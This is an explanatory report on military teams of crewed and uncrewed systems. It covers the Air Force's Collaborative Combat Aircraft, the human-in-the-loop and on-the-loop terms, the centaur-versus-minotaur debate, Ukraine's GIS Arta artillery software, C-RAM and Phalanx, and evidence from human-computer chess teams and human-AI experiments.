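# Human direction and machine direction in military teams of crewed and uncrewed systems

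## Crewed and uncrewed systems working as teams

Manned-unmanned teaming is the military term for crewed and uncrewed systems operating together on one task. The members of such a team can be aircraft, ships, ground vehicles or soldiers on foot. For example, a fighter pilot can assign tasks to uncrewed jets flying alongside. The US Air Force tried this with a single jet in early October 2026, when the pilot of an F-22, a crewed stealth fighter, sent orders to a YFQ-44A Fury, an uncrewed aircraft made by Anduril. According to *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026), the pilot gave "high-level directives", and software on board the Fury interpreted them and carried them out in real time, flying manoeuvres and performing simulated combat tasks. The Air Force compared the pilot to a quarterback, who calls a play in American football and relies on teammates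 to run it. Crewed fighters had flown next to the same kind of aircraft during the summer but had not controlled it, according to *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026).

### The Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The Fury belongs to the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme, through which the Air Force is buying uncrewed jets to fly and fight with its crewed fighters. The Air Force ordered the Fury and the programme's other aircraft, General Atomics' Vengeance, into production in June 2026. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* gives officials' targets as more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually, with continuous competition between suppliers to drive down the cost. Stassis reported that the service now also aims to have 500 by 2032.

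None of these aircraft is in operational service yet. Both types have fired an air-to-air missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert, the Fury in July 2026 and the Vengeance in November. *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (Minadeo, DefenseScoop, 2026) put the Pentagon's fiscal 2027 request at $996.5 million for the programme, plus $150 million for advance procurement. On 3 December, *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reported that two aircraft of each type had flown to Florida for Emerald Flag, where they were to join crewed fighters in a large exercise for the first time. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, director of operations for the unit preparing them for service, had said in September that he hoped pilots would begin to build "trust in the CCA" there. He also wanted to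 find out whether the radio and the button that pilots push to say "target" worked. What outsiders know about how these teams divide work therefore comes from tests, company accounts and official promises, not from combat.

The pilot decides what the uncrewed aircraft should do. In a trial in February 2026, for example, GA-ASI, the General Atomics company that builds the Vengeance, had an F-22 command an MQ-20 Avenger, an older uncrewed jet that the company has used as a stand-in for more than five years. Through a cockpit interface, the F-22's pilot could order the Avenger to perform a tactical manoeuvre, change its waypoints (the points that mark its route), fly a combat air patrol or engage an airborne threat. The orders differ in how much they leave to the machine. With a new waypoint, it has little to work out beyond the flying. On a patrol it also chooses headings, speeds and turns,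 and in an engagement it chooses at least some of the tactics. The Air Force plans to buy F-22 control kits that include tablets, according to the fiscal 2026 budget proposal quoted by TWZ.

The aircraft determines how to carry out the order, and this already includes some air combat. In *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, Stassis (2026) reported in November that Shield AI's autonomy software, Hivemind, had for the first time enabled several CCAs to fly in formation and to execute tactics against enemy aircraft beyond visual range.

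A software update could shift work from the pilot to the machine, or back again, without changing the aircraft. The U.S. Air Force buys the software separately from the aircraft, from a pool of six vendors, and expects to pick a primary supplier by summer 2027. It also owns the common architecture that lets any vendor's software run on different airframes.

The Air Force has been more definite about weapons. *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the U.S. Air Force's account of the Fury's missile shot in July 2026, states that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons". The decision to release a weapon rests solely with a human operator, who keeps command and control of the aircraft at all times. In the same release, General Dale White, who manages the Pentagon's most critical weapon programmes, said the tests had shown that the aircraft can "execute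 the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

These two statements are compatible if a person decides to shoot and the aircraft then carries out the steps of firing. But they leave open how specific that decision must be. One pilot might pick out a single hostile aircraft and approve a single missile. Another might approve, for the next ten minutes, any shot at a certain type of aircraft inside a certain block of sky. White's "parameters" could cover both, although the second is much harder to reconcile with the promise that no CCA will employ weapons autonomously.

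The human operator can also be someone other than the pilot flying alongside. A Vengeance prototype flew for more than four hours in February 2026 under an operator on the ground, Military Times (2026) reported, and in August the U.S. Air Force spent three days in Ohio testing portable command posts for CCAs from five vendors. Trevithick and Altman add that the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps want to be able to pass control of their CCAs back and forth during operations. Several people might then direct the same aircraft during one flight.

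### Remote control, autonomy and the loop

Even a simple uncrewed system can work in a team with a crewed one. In 1944 the US Navy sent TDR-1 assault drones against Japanese positions in the South Pacific while crews in accompanying aircraft controlled them from six to eight miles away. *Your Grandfather's Manned-Unmanned Teaming* (Macak and Jensen, 2017) counts 29 hits from 46 of these drones in September and October. The Navy cancelled the project a month after the first strike, when commanders in the Pacific were winning with crewed aircraft and saw little need for it. This was manned-unmanned teaming by remote control, in which a person at a distance steers the machine and makes its choices for it.

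Autonomy is a machine's capacity to carry out a task by choosing the steps itself. The Fury showed some autonomy in October, when its software turned the F-22 pilot's directives into specific manoeuvres. Autonomy varies in degree and from task to task, so an aircraft may fly autonomously but have no autonomy in choosing targets. The Air Force calls its CCAs "semi-autonomous" for roughly this reason.

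A second set of terms describes a person's role in the machine's actions. The "loop" is the cycle in which a system detects something, selects a response and acts. A person in the loop must approve each action before the machine can take it. A person on the loop can only stop or change what the machine is doing. When a person is out of the loop, nobody can approve, stop or change the machine's actions.

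The American C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar system) can illustrate all three positions. It is a rapid-fire gun, controlled by a radar and a computer, that shoots down incoming projectiles. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, explain that the gun can find and destroy targets without supervision, but that US doctrine puts an operator in the loop to authorise each engagement. This is meant to reduce the risk of fratricide, the killing of one's own side by mistake. If the gun fired by itself while the operator watched and could halt it, as with some similar systems, the operator would be on the loop. If the crew switched the gun on and left, they would be out of the loop. Militaries have a practical reason to move people from the first position to the second, because shells arrive quickly and waiting for approval can slow a force's tempo, the speed at which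 it observes, decides and acts relative to its enemy, until the approval comes too late to be useful.

By these definitions, the pilot in a CCA team has two roles at once. A person is in the loop for the release of a missile, if the Air Force keeps to its stated principle. The pilot is closer to being on the loop for the flying, because the software picks each turn without the pilot's approval and the pilot can send a new order if the result looks wrong. The phrase "a human in the loop" therefore describes only one of the team's functions.

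The loop terms have another limitation, which matters more here. They all describe how much say a person has in a machine's actions, so they do not cover a soldier who carries out a task assigned by a machine.

### Centaurs and minotaurs

Two images from Greek myth cover human direction and machine direction. The defence analyst Paul Scharre proposed the centaur in 2016 because he thought the debate about autonomous weapons offered a false choice between humans and automation. The centaur, with its human head and horse's body, stands for a team in which people direct machines. Scharre argued that most such teams would outperform people or machines fighting separately.

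In 2023, the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke responded to Scharre by proposing the minotaur, which has a bull's head and a human body, as a symbol for teams in which a machine directs people. They expect such teams to become common because software has advanced faster at planning and targeting than robots have at physical work.

Defense officials took up the idea of the centaur early. In 2017, Macak and Jensen described the Pentagon's "third offset strategy", a plan to regain an advantage over rivals through new technology, as treating the various forms of human-machine teaming as kinds of centaur. Sparrow and Henschke find the same view in three American planning documents. The Defense Department's roadmap for uncrewed systems, for 2017 to 2042, stresses human-machine teaming and makes collaboration between people and uncrewed systems a requirement of future operations. The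 Army's roadmap for uncrewed aircraft, for 2010 to 2035, makes manned-unmanned teaming a key goal, and the Navy's *Unmanned Campaign Framework* of 2021 also gives it a prominent place.

Sparrow and Henschke concede that the term "teaming" is compatible with many relationships between people and machines, but they infer from the context and examples that the planners pictured people in charge. The leading projects of the time included a light robotic combat vehicle for the Army, the Air Force's Skyborg and an Australian uncrewed jet first known as Loyal Wingman. Their promoters almost always presented them as ways to make human fighters more effective. (The Australian jet, now the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, flew with a US F-15EX in an exercise in the Pacific in 2026.) None of this resembles the sort of team Sparrow and Henschke have in mind, in which people might haul shells to a gun while software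 picks the targets. Their reading of the planners seems right, but the planners may never have considered putting machines in charge, so the roadmaps are weak evidence of a settled policy against it.

The U.S. Air Force takes a firmer position in its July 2026 release on the Fury, where it calls the retention of human oversight a "foundational principle" of the CCA programme. Military Times likewise describes the aim of such teaming as letting pilots delegate tactical tasks to drones while they retain command authority. But the release covers a single programme, and its promise concerns control over the uncrewed aircraft and its weapons. It contains no rule about what the software may tell the pilot to do. A team could keep that promise, with a person approving every missile, while software decided where the pilot should fly and which target to approve next.

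The Pentagon expects to have many of these systems. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring military drone operations together. It would be the country's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*), equal in rank to those that run American operations in whole regions of the world. Each armed service is also to set up its own component, according to Myers and Tucker (2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command is planned to start in late 2027. On 30 November 2026, the officials preparing it issued a memo with near-term deadlines (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

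The Air Force says that people will be in charge of its own teams of crewed and uncrewed jets. Sparrow and Henschke think that machines will often direct people in much of the rest of war, especially on land and at sea, regardless of what the plans assume.

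## What it means to direct a team

Sparrow and Henschke define minotaurs as teams of people under the "control, supervision, or command" of artificial intelligence. They do not distinguish between the three, and their argument also depends on a fourth relation, advice. The differences matter because an army could allow software to do one of these things while forbidding another.

Software that helps an army move a convoy of lorries advises if it suggests a route and the convoy's commander is free to choose another. It supervises if it tracks the lorries and can stop one that leaves the route. It controls the drivers if it tells them each turn to take as they drive, and they follow its instructions. It would command them if the army's rules gave it the right to order the convoy to set out and obliged the drivers to obey.

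Directing people means deciding what they are to do, so control and command both count as direction. Software that can only stop a lorry decides less, since the driver still chooses where to go. Advice counts as direction only if people always follow it in practice.

Blair Wilcox and Chase Metcalf, who teach at the US Army War College, distinguish command from control in *Human Agency in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, a War Room podcast episode that draws on many wargames. They think AI excels at the "science of control", such as processing data and speeding up staff work, but cannot master the "art of command", which takes ethical judgement, empathy and the ability to inspire. They may be right, but software that only controlled people could still determine most of what a soldier does in a day, as it already does for some warehouse workers.

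### Formal and effective authority

Formal authority is the right to decide, assigned by rules or rank. Effective authority is the power to make one's judgement prevail in practice. People can have formal authority over a machine but very little effective authority. In 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, people were in the loop both times, but automation contributed to their not understanding what the system did. For the same reason, Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns that placing a human in front of a machine does not automatically reduce the risks.

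Horowitz and Scharre's *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015) names three components of such control, which are also conditions for making formal authority over a weapon effective. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that their action is lawful. The weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, must give them effective control over its use.

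Software is usually in the opposite position from the Patriot crews, because it has no rank but people may follow its recommendations every time. Anyone who looked only at regulations would therefore conclude that people are in charge almost everywhere. "We need to look at how these systems operate in practice," Sparrow said in a conversation with Scharre for the Army War College (Scharre and Sparrow, *AI: Centaurs Versus Minotaurs*, 2023).

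The same caution applies to scales of autonomy. *Losing the Loop*, from INSS at the US National Defense University, starts its scale with "assistive AI", which gathers data and makes recommendations while a person remains the "direct decision-maker". That describes the formal arrangement, but if the person accepts every recommendation without being able to judge it, even this software has effective authority.

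### Five tests

Five questions help to establish who directs a team:

1. Who sets the goal?
2. Who assigns the tasks that serve it?
3. Whose judgement prevails when a person and the machine disagree?
4. Who can override a decision in the time available?
5. What does it cost to refuse?

The questions about goals and tasks show where decisions come from. The others show whether anyone else could have changed them.

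Agreement between people and machines is weak evidence of who directs a team. An officer who approves all 500 of a machine's recommendations may have deferred to it each time, or may have checked each recommendation and found it sound. Only the cases in which she thinks the machine is wrong show whose judgement prevails.

### A gun crew and GIS Arta

Ukraine's artillery software provides a documented case to try the tests on. GIS Arta is a program that matches targets with guns, much as Uber matches passengers with drivers. It evolved from ArtOS, a ballistic calculator that Yaroslav Sherstyuk wrote in his spare time while serving as an artillery officer. New America's *How Ukraine’s “Uber for Artillery” is Leading the Software War Against Russia* (2023) gives the fullest description of how it works:

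- Drones, satellites, observers with phones, and radars that trace shells back to enemy guns supply possible targets.
- A user selects a target on a touchscreen.
- An algorithm weighs the target's type, position and range, and assigns a "fire mission" to a unit that has marked itself as available. It also considers ammunition, so a mortar team might get soldiers in the open while a howitzer gets a vehicle. Several guns in different places can get the same target.
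- The crew fires and then moves, within minutes, before Russian guns can reply.

The time from acquiring a target to the fire mission can be as little as 30 to 45 seconds.

Accounts differ on how much GIS Arta decides. According to New America, batteries within range light up once the user has picked a target, so the user may then choose among them. Kim's *Ukraine Destroys Russian Troops with 'Uber App' Program* cites a report in the London *Times* that the program itself selects the weapon. *Ukraine Conflict*, a June 2022 article, describes it as distributing "requests" for fire support to the nearest available platforms, and *GIS for the Armed Forces of Ukraine* presents it as a tool for command posts. The program's output may also pass through an officer before it reaches the gun. In the related ArtOS system, the gun commander's tablet receives its commands and targeting data from the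 senior battery officer's terminal, according to ArtOS's *Terminal GC*.

Suppose, then, that GIS Arta assigns a target to a howitzer crew. A battery officer has ten seconds to veto the mission, and a general has ranked the targets in advance, with rocket launchers ahead of supply lorries. (The veto, the ten seconds and the ranking are hypothetical. The rest follows the published accounts.)

The general sets the goal, and the user makes it specific by selecting the rocket launcher on the touchscreen. If the program picks the gun, the program assigns the task. The crew sees its next task on a screen and has no part in choosing it beyond marking itself as available.

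If the officer looks at the drone's video and thinks the rocket launcher might be a tractor, she can veto the mission, and her judgement prevails over the program's. The crew would seldom have grounds to disagree with the program, because they cannot see the target and may know little more than its coordinates.

Ten seconds is enough to catch some mistakes. In April 1999, during the Kosovo war, an American F-15E launched a guided weapon at coordinates where a Serbian radar was supposed to be. The picture from the weapon's nose became clearer 12 seconds before impact. With three seconds left, the crew member guiding it steered it into an empty field because the target looked like a church. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre's 2016 report for CNAS, quotes the story. The battery officer could recognise a tractor in the same way if she had the video. But she could not work out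 in ten seconds whether a different gun would have been a better choice, so the program's choice of gun would go unchecked.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that short decision windows and automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output) turn supervision into rubber-stamping. In this example, that fairly describes how the officer treats the choice of gun, but it describes her check on the target less well.

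The consequences of refusing are the least documented part. An Uber driver who declines a ride loses a fare, but New America mentions no rule on whether a Ukrainian crew can mark itself as unavailable without punishment. Refusing could also leave nearby infantry without support. If the officer has to justify each veto but none of her approvals, she will probably veto less often than the rules would lead one to expect.

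By these tests, the general directs the force's priorities, the program directs the crew's next task, and the officer has effective authority to correct glaring errors about the target.

Sparrow and Henschke cite the *Times* report as a sign that Ukraine had taken steps towards letting a computer "allocate targets or even aim and fire weapons". They define minotaur warfighting as people carrying and loading weapons while machines choose the targets, aim and fire. New America describes GIS Arta as leaving the choice of target to a person. The system therefore only partly fit the definition in 2023, and it is weaker evidence for Sparrow and Henschke's forecast than the comparison with Uber suggests.

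Newer Ukrainian systems do not settle the matter. In June 2026, the 7th Rapid Response Corps' *“Prometheus” brings firepower* (2026) described software that coordinates the corps's artillery in real time. The corps's chief of artillery, Colonel Vitalii Serdiuk, said that it helps commanders assess the situation and decide more quickly, which is how one would describe an adviser. KRIP-A, another Ukrainian system, automates work at the gun. Its developer says that the gun commander's terminal controls the process automatically (Militarnyi's *Ukraine Develops Automated Artillery Fire Control System Based on KRIP-A System*). The company also plans to use KRIP-A in ground robots, partly to reduce the number of people that artillery needs (Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine develops automated artillery fire control system KRIP-A*, 2026), which would leave fewer people for the software to direct.

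### C-RAM and Phalanx

C-RAM is an American gun that shoots down incoming shells and rockets once an operator approves. Scharre presents it as a model of human-machine teaming, but Sparrow and Henschke suspect that it and Phalanx, the ship's gun it is based on, are minotaurs. They reason that the machine is in charge if the person in the loop is unlikely to contradict it.

According to Scharre's CNAS report, the software marks off a "Do Not Engage Sector" around friendly aircraft. The operator verifies that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, then presses a button to authorise the shot. One operator wrote that the crew "do not aim or execute any sort of direct control" over the firing. Scharre compares this person to a circuit breaker in a financial market, because each target needs a new approval and so one error cannot set off a series of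 mistaken shots.

But Scharre writes that without training and a culture that encourages operators to take an active part, the Patriot crews' unwarranted trust would recur and leave a human "in the loop in name only". He therefore agrees with Sparrow and Henschke about what would make C-RAM a minotaur, but disagrees with them about how its operators behave. Sparrow and Henschke offer their view of the operators only as something they "suspect", and they give no figures on how often operators refuse a shot or whether they are right to.

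The tests can narrow the dispute. People set C-RAM's goal, which is to protect a base. The machine picks out the targets, which also determines what the operator checks next. If the operator does nothing, the gun does not fire, so it still needs human approval when time runs out. But the operator is under pressure to approve, because a shell wrongly rejected may land on the base. A wrong approval could kill a friendly aircrew, so the operator has reason to be cautious about both approving and refusing.

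Phalanx has an automatic mode for attacks with too many missiles for its crew to handle one at a time. In this mode, it fires without waiting for approval, and the crew can intervene only by switching it off. The machine therefore has effective authority over each shot. Scharre counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that have similar modes.

It is less clear that the machine directs anybody. A gun that fires by itself does not tell its crew what to do. Sparrow and Henschke argue that the weapon can still be the minotaur's head, and the support team its body, because even "autonomous" weapons need people to load, repair and maintain them. That stretches the image too far, since a ship's engine also makes work for mechanics but does not direct them. Phalanx would direct its maintainers if its software decided who should do which job and when, and their officers merely passed on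 its decisions.

### The problem of level

Whether a team looks like a minotaur or a centaur depends on where one draws its boundary. A C-RAM operator may take each task from a machine, but a human commander decided where to put the gun. Sparrow and Henschke accept that the boundary matters, writing that if AI systems became squad leaders, one would hope that human officers commanded them, and that if a nation's top general were an AI, its civilian leaders would presumably set the war's objectives.

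*Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, shows that whether people or machines direct a team can depend on where the team's boundary is drawn. In Ukraine, a strike by a single small drone can take three to six people, including a pilot and a commander who decides to attack. People direct this team. Software above it tracks the drones and assigns tasks, and CSIS expects such software soon to select and engage targets with no operator in the loop. A wider boundary would then include a machine that directs the whole operation.

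The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons covers those that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". In June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered an update to the directive within 90 days. CSIS wants the definition to include the software that commands drones as well as the drones. Even that definition might not cover a program that orders a human gun crew to fire, since the crew's role in firing could count as an operator's intervention.

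One can also extend the boundary in time. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, argues that the department should define appropriate human judgement throughout the engagement process instead of fixating on what an operator can do after activating a weapon. On that view, the general who ranked the targets helps direct the gun crew, even if he is not supervising them when they fire.

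Sparrow and Henschke concede that the contrast between centaurs and minotaurs is "undoubtedly overdrawn", and it may seem empty if one can always find a person in charge at some higher level. They argue, however, that identifying the levels at which machines are in charge helps in understanding what different teams can and cannot do well. They also argue that the ethical questions look very different once one accepts that some people are effectively under a machine's command, even if other people command the machine.

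This reply is convincing. In a human army, a captain who takes orders from a colonel still commands a lieutenant. Direction holds between particular members of a team over particular decisions, so a program that sends a soldier across a field directs that soldier, even if a general approved the program. The problem of level does, however, undermine any label for a whole force. "Humans are in charge" is true of almost every army at some level, so a soldier can't learn from it whether a person or a program chose the field.

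### Four types of warfare

Lushenko and Sparrow categorize military uses of AI by the level of decision they serve, either tactical decisions on the battlefield or strategic decisions about the war as a whole, and by whether humans or machines have oversight. Paul Lushenko, an Army War College instructor, sets out these categories in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023).

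| | Human oversight | Machine oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical decisions | Centaur: people control machines in combat | Minotaur: machines control people in combat |
| Strategic decisions | Mosaic: algorithms help people to choose and carry out a strategy | Singleton, or "AI-general": machines shape the course of the war |

The grid is useful for surveys. In Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke's *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military*, a podcast recorded about a year after the minotaur article, Lushenko explained that the grid breaks AI down into attributes that researchers can test. They can change one attribute in a scenario and see whether respondents' opinions change.

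Lushenko's typology does not fully describe who directs whom. It omits the operational level, between single battles and the whole war, where staffs coordinate many units and allocate forces. Its "machine oversight" category also covers two different arrangements. Lushenko introduces systems with little human oversight as "killer robots", which people leave to act alone, but then defines minotaur warfare as machine control of humans. A drone that attacks with nobody watching would therefore be in the same category as a patrol that takes its orders from software, although the drone directs no one.

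The grid also omits time and the consequences of refusing, so it does not distinguish an officer with a real veto from one who has the right to object but no chance to do so. One force can occupy several boxes at once. A headquarters that uses algorithms to compare strategies is mosaic, while a program on the same front may be assigning targets to gun crews.

Even the inventors of the minotaur concept do not place it consistently on the grid. The 2023 article describes the "ultimate minotaur fighting force" as one under an AI general, which is a singleton on the grid. In the podcast, Henschke said that the decisions they had in mind were much more likely to be strategic than decisions about whether to kill. Sparrow, however, doubted that orders such as "Win this war" were the right level to hand over to AI. Modern War Institute's *Strategic Centaurs* instead extends the term "centaur" to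 human strategists who work with AI, roughly the grid's mosaic type.

### Mission command and detailed tasking

Orders also differ in how much they leave open. Under mission command, a superior states what to achieve and why, and subordinates work out how. NATO describes it as a style that gives "the ‘what’, without necessarily prescribing the ‘how’". Under detailed command, the superior also prescribes the steps. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* traces mission command to nineteenth-century Prussia, where armies had come to move too fast and too far for one commander to control a battle centrally. The article objects to the common description of mission command as "centralised planning and decentralised execution". It argues that subordinates carry out the orders in any army, including Russia's, and that real mission command centralises only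 the intent.

John Boyd, the American colonel who developed the idea that armies win by deciding faster than their enemies, compared the German version to a contract. The subordinate agrees to serve the superior's intent, and in return the superior allows wide freedom in how to achieve it. This gives the subordinate some authority that obedience alone does not. If a lieutenant is ordered to take a hill to protect a road, and the enemy appears elsewhere on the road, the lieutenant can decide not to take the hill.

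Machines can receive similar direction. An F-22 pilot who tells an uncrewed jet to fly a patrol gives it a purpose and leaves the turns to its software. GIS Arta gives gun crews much less freedom. Their fire mission names the target, and the program has already checked whether their ammunition suits it. *Ukraine Conflict* calls the system "decentralised" in the sense that its network sends requests to nearby guns, not that crews may choose their targets.

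Software could in principle direct people by intent too. It might tell a platoon to keep the enemy off a bridge until dusk, and the platoon's lieutenant would then decide most of what the soldiers did. But a program that optimises across many units may need to assign tasks in detail, because if one crew improvises, the calculation that gave the other crews their targets may no longer hold. Boyd also thought the German system was fast because of what commanders and subordinates could leave unsaid, which is hard to put into a program.

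Whether AI will weaken mission command depends partly on what armies use it to produce. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* suggests that Western armies, with their tradition of delegation, may be well placed to use AI to empower subordinates. It also predicts that junior leaders under time pressure will follow a machine's recommendations without much scrutiny. CSIS reports that Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management software, started in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew up to show soldiers in Donbas what was in front of them. A crew can choose among the targets on such a map, but it has little to decide if it receives only one target and has seconds to fire.

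## The case for human direction

The standard case for putting people in charge of mixed teams comes from Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former US Army Ranger. He made it in 2016, in the law-journal article "Centaur Warfighting" and in a report on autonomous weapons for CNAS.

### Scharre's argument

1. People and machines have different strengths. Machines are faster, more precise and more reliable, and people are more flexible.
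2. Machines judge poorly in situations that their designers did not foresee.
3. War poses moral choices that need human judgement.
4. Therefore a team of people and machines, led by people, will do better than either alone.

Scharre calls machines "brittle", meaning they can outperform people at a narrow task but fail badly outside it. His main example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty on 26 September 1983, when a new warning system reported that five American nuclear missiles were on their way. Petrov thought a real first strike would involve far more than five, so he reported a malfunction. He was right. The satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as launches. Scharre argues that an autonomous system in Petrov's place would have done "whatever it was programmed to do".

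Scharre divides an operator's work into three roles. An "essential operator" does something the weapon can't work without, such as steering it. A "moral agent" judges whether the target justifies the harm to bystanders. A "fail-safe" steps in if the weapon malfunctions or the situation changes. The F-15E crew that steered its weapon away from a church over Serbia in 1999 filled all three roles. Nobody needs to steer a GPS-guided bomb, but a crew that could see the target and call off the bomb could still act as moral agent and fail-safe. Scharre expects machines to take over much of the operating, often with better results, but thinks the other two roles may be far harder to automate.

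A human operator can be a useful fail-safe without preventing every accident. The Patriot crews did not prevent the 2003 shoot-downs, but they halted the system once they saw something was wrong. Scharre thinks a fully autonomous battery could have kept killing friendly aircrews until it ran out of missiles. People are also harder to hack than machines in some ways, since a soldier ordered over the radio to attack friendly forces may well suspect a trick.

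If people and machines have different strengths, that is a reason to combine them, but it doesn't show which should lead. Sparrow and Henschke start from the same premise as Scharre but conclude that machines will often be in charge. Scharre's case for human direction works only if directing a team depends mostly on things people do better, and if the team knows when to rely on which member. If an officer overrules the software when it is right and defers to it when it is wrong, the team will do worse than the software alone.

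Scharre originally made the claim about brittleness conditional. In *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare*, Scharre (2015) expected machines to have significant limitations "barring major advances" in methods such as neural networks. Those advances came, and in his 2023 conversation with Sparrow, Scharre said that the progress of the previous 18 to 24 months had particularly surprised him and that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, matched people on a whole range of cognitive tasks. Modern systems may still be brittle in war, but showing this now requires evidence from those systems.

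### Chess

Scharre's evidence that a human and a machine together outperform either one alone came from chess. CNAS (2015) promoted his work by stating that human-machine teams were the best in chess and that "they will be the best in combat as well".

The world champion Garry Kasparov lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. A year later he introduced "advanced chess", in which each player consults a computer during the game. *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010) describes a 2005 "freestyle" tournament, which allowed any combination of people and machines. Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. Two American amateurs with three computers won the tournament, beating grandmasters who had better machines. Kasparov concluded that a good process for working with the computers mattered more than the strength of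 either the player or the computer.

*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) reports that a mixed human-computer team won each of eight freestyle chess tournaments between 2005 and 2008, although programs could already beat any human. The computer chess expert Kenneth Regan later compared such teams with computers playing alone, using a 2013 version of Stockfish to analyse the moves (*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*). The economist Tyler Cowen reported in Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013) that mixed teams had played a striking share of the most accurate games in Regan's data. Cowen added that the person had to know what he was doing, and his post's subtitle suggested that a turning point might be near.

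Scharre's CNAS report uses chess to support a lasting division of labour between people and machines, but the footnote citing that post undercuts this argument. He wrote there that when a player has only 30 to 60 seconds to make a move, the person adds nothing to the computer and may introduce errors. He expected that time limit to grow as computers improved, until people added nothing however much time they had.

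Correspondence chess, in which players can take days over a move, gave people the best chance to keep contributing. Hans Berliner won its fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses, and Jon Edwards won a North American event in 1996 with nine more, as Edwards recalls in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. The engines then on sale were too weak to matter much. Edwards later won the 32nd world championship, where players could use the latest engines. According to the US Chess forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, nobody in that final except the last-place player won or lost more than two games. These results are what one would expect if the players added little to the engines, but they do not prove it, because two excellent teams might also draw most of their games.

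By 2023 Scharre had accepted the result. "The human just gets in the way," he told Sparrow.

Shoresh and Loewenstein's simulations help explain why a weaker partner can be useful at first but not later. Each team combined Maia, a chess program that imitates strong amateur players, with Leela, which learned chess only by playing against itself. When the two disagreed about a move, a third program, the "manager", picked one of their suggestions. The teams played 1,000 games against Stockfish, scoring one point for a win and half a point for a draw.

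When the two partners were similar in strength, Maia alone averaged 0.40 points a game and Leela alone averaged 0.35. With a strong chess engine as manager, the team averaged between 0.48 and 0.50. With a manager that had not been taught the rules and had learned only which partner to trust in which positions, it averaged 0.54. An "oracle" manager reached 0.80, but it could simulate how the opponent would respond, which no manager could do in a real game.

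They then replaced Leela with stronger and stronger versions. The gains shrank, and in the two most unequal teams neither realistic manager did better than Leela alone. The oracle still made large gains there by using Maia's suggestions in a few positions where they mattered a great deal. A weaker partner can therefore be worth having, but only if someone can recognise the few decisions on which to follow its advice. No human took part in these games, so they do not show how well a person would recognise those decisions. They do suggest that an officer whose judgement is usually worse than the software's will have trouble knowing when hers is better.

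### The shepherd model

Kasparov responded by proposing a smaller role for people. In Wired's *Garry Kasparov Has Made Peace With AI* (2020), he compared them to shepherds who "nudge the flock of intelligent algorithms" one way or another and leave the rest to the machines. In this model, the person mainly matches machines to tasks. Scharre explains that someone might pick one program to play chess and another to write poetry, but would not help either one do its task.

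This job also calls for different people. Kasparov said he would rather pair a powerful radiology system with an experienced nurse than with a top professor, because the nurse would understand that she should add little, while the professor would want to challenge the machine. In a military headquarters, the equivalent would be a commander who picks a targeting program, tells it to protect a bridge and then lets it assign targets. He still sets the goal, but the program directs the gun crews. The shepherd model is therefore compatible with Sparrow and Henschke's forecast, and the crews may find it hard to distinguish from a minotaur.

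Kasparov's reason for keeping a human shepherd was that people set goals and look for ways to achieve them, while a machine "can only do the second part". He also doubted that machines could carry knowledge from one open-ended field to another, which general-purpose language models have since done. Technical progress could also disprove his point about goals if it is about what machines can do, but is less likely to if it is about who is entitled to choose a war's aims.

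Feldman, Dant and Dreany (2024), in *War Elephants*, propose a similar role for people in combat. They compare autonomous weapons to war elephants, which could act on their own but fought best with a mahout, a handler who knew the animal well. Their "AI operators" would watch for patterns in how the weapons behave, since a person approving every shot could not keep up. They also expect AI to have difficulty with surprises, as the elephants did. When Antigonus Gonatas besieged Megara in 266 BC, the defenders covered pigs in tar, set them alight and drove them at his elephants, which had not been trained for this and fled.

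Gonatas afterwards housed pigs with his elephants so that the elephants would get used to them. An army can similarly retrain its software after each surprise, and then it no longer needs a person to handle that one. People remain useful as long as the enemy keeps finding new surprises, which is more likely in war than in chess, where the rules limit what an opponent can do.

### Experiments on people working with AI

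Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested the centaur claim across many tasks. They screened 5,126 papers and kept 74, published between January 2020 and June 2023, which reported 106 experiments and 370 results. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. The researchers compared each combination with whichever of the two did better alone.

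They expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, which gives the difference in standard deviations. A *g* of 0.5 means the combination did half a standard deviation better, and a negative *g* means it did worse.

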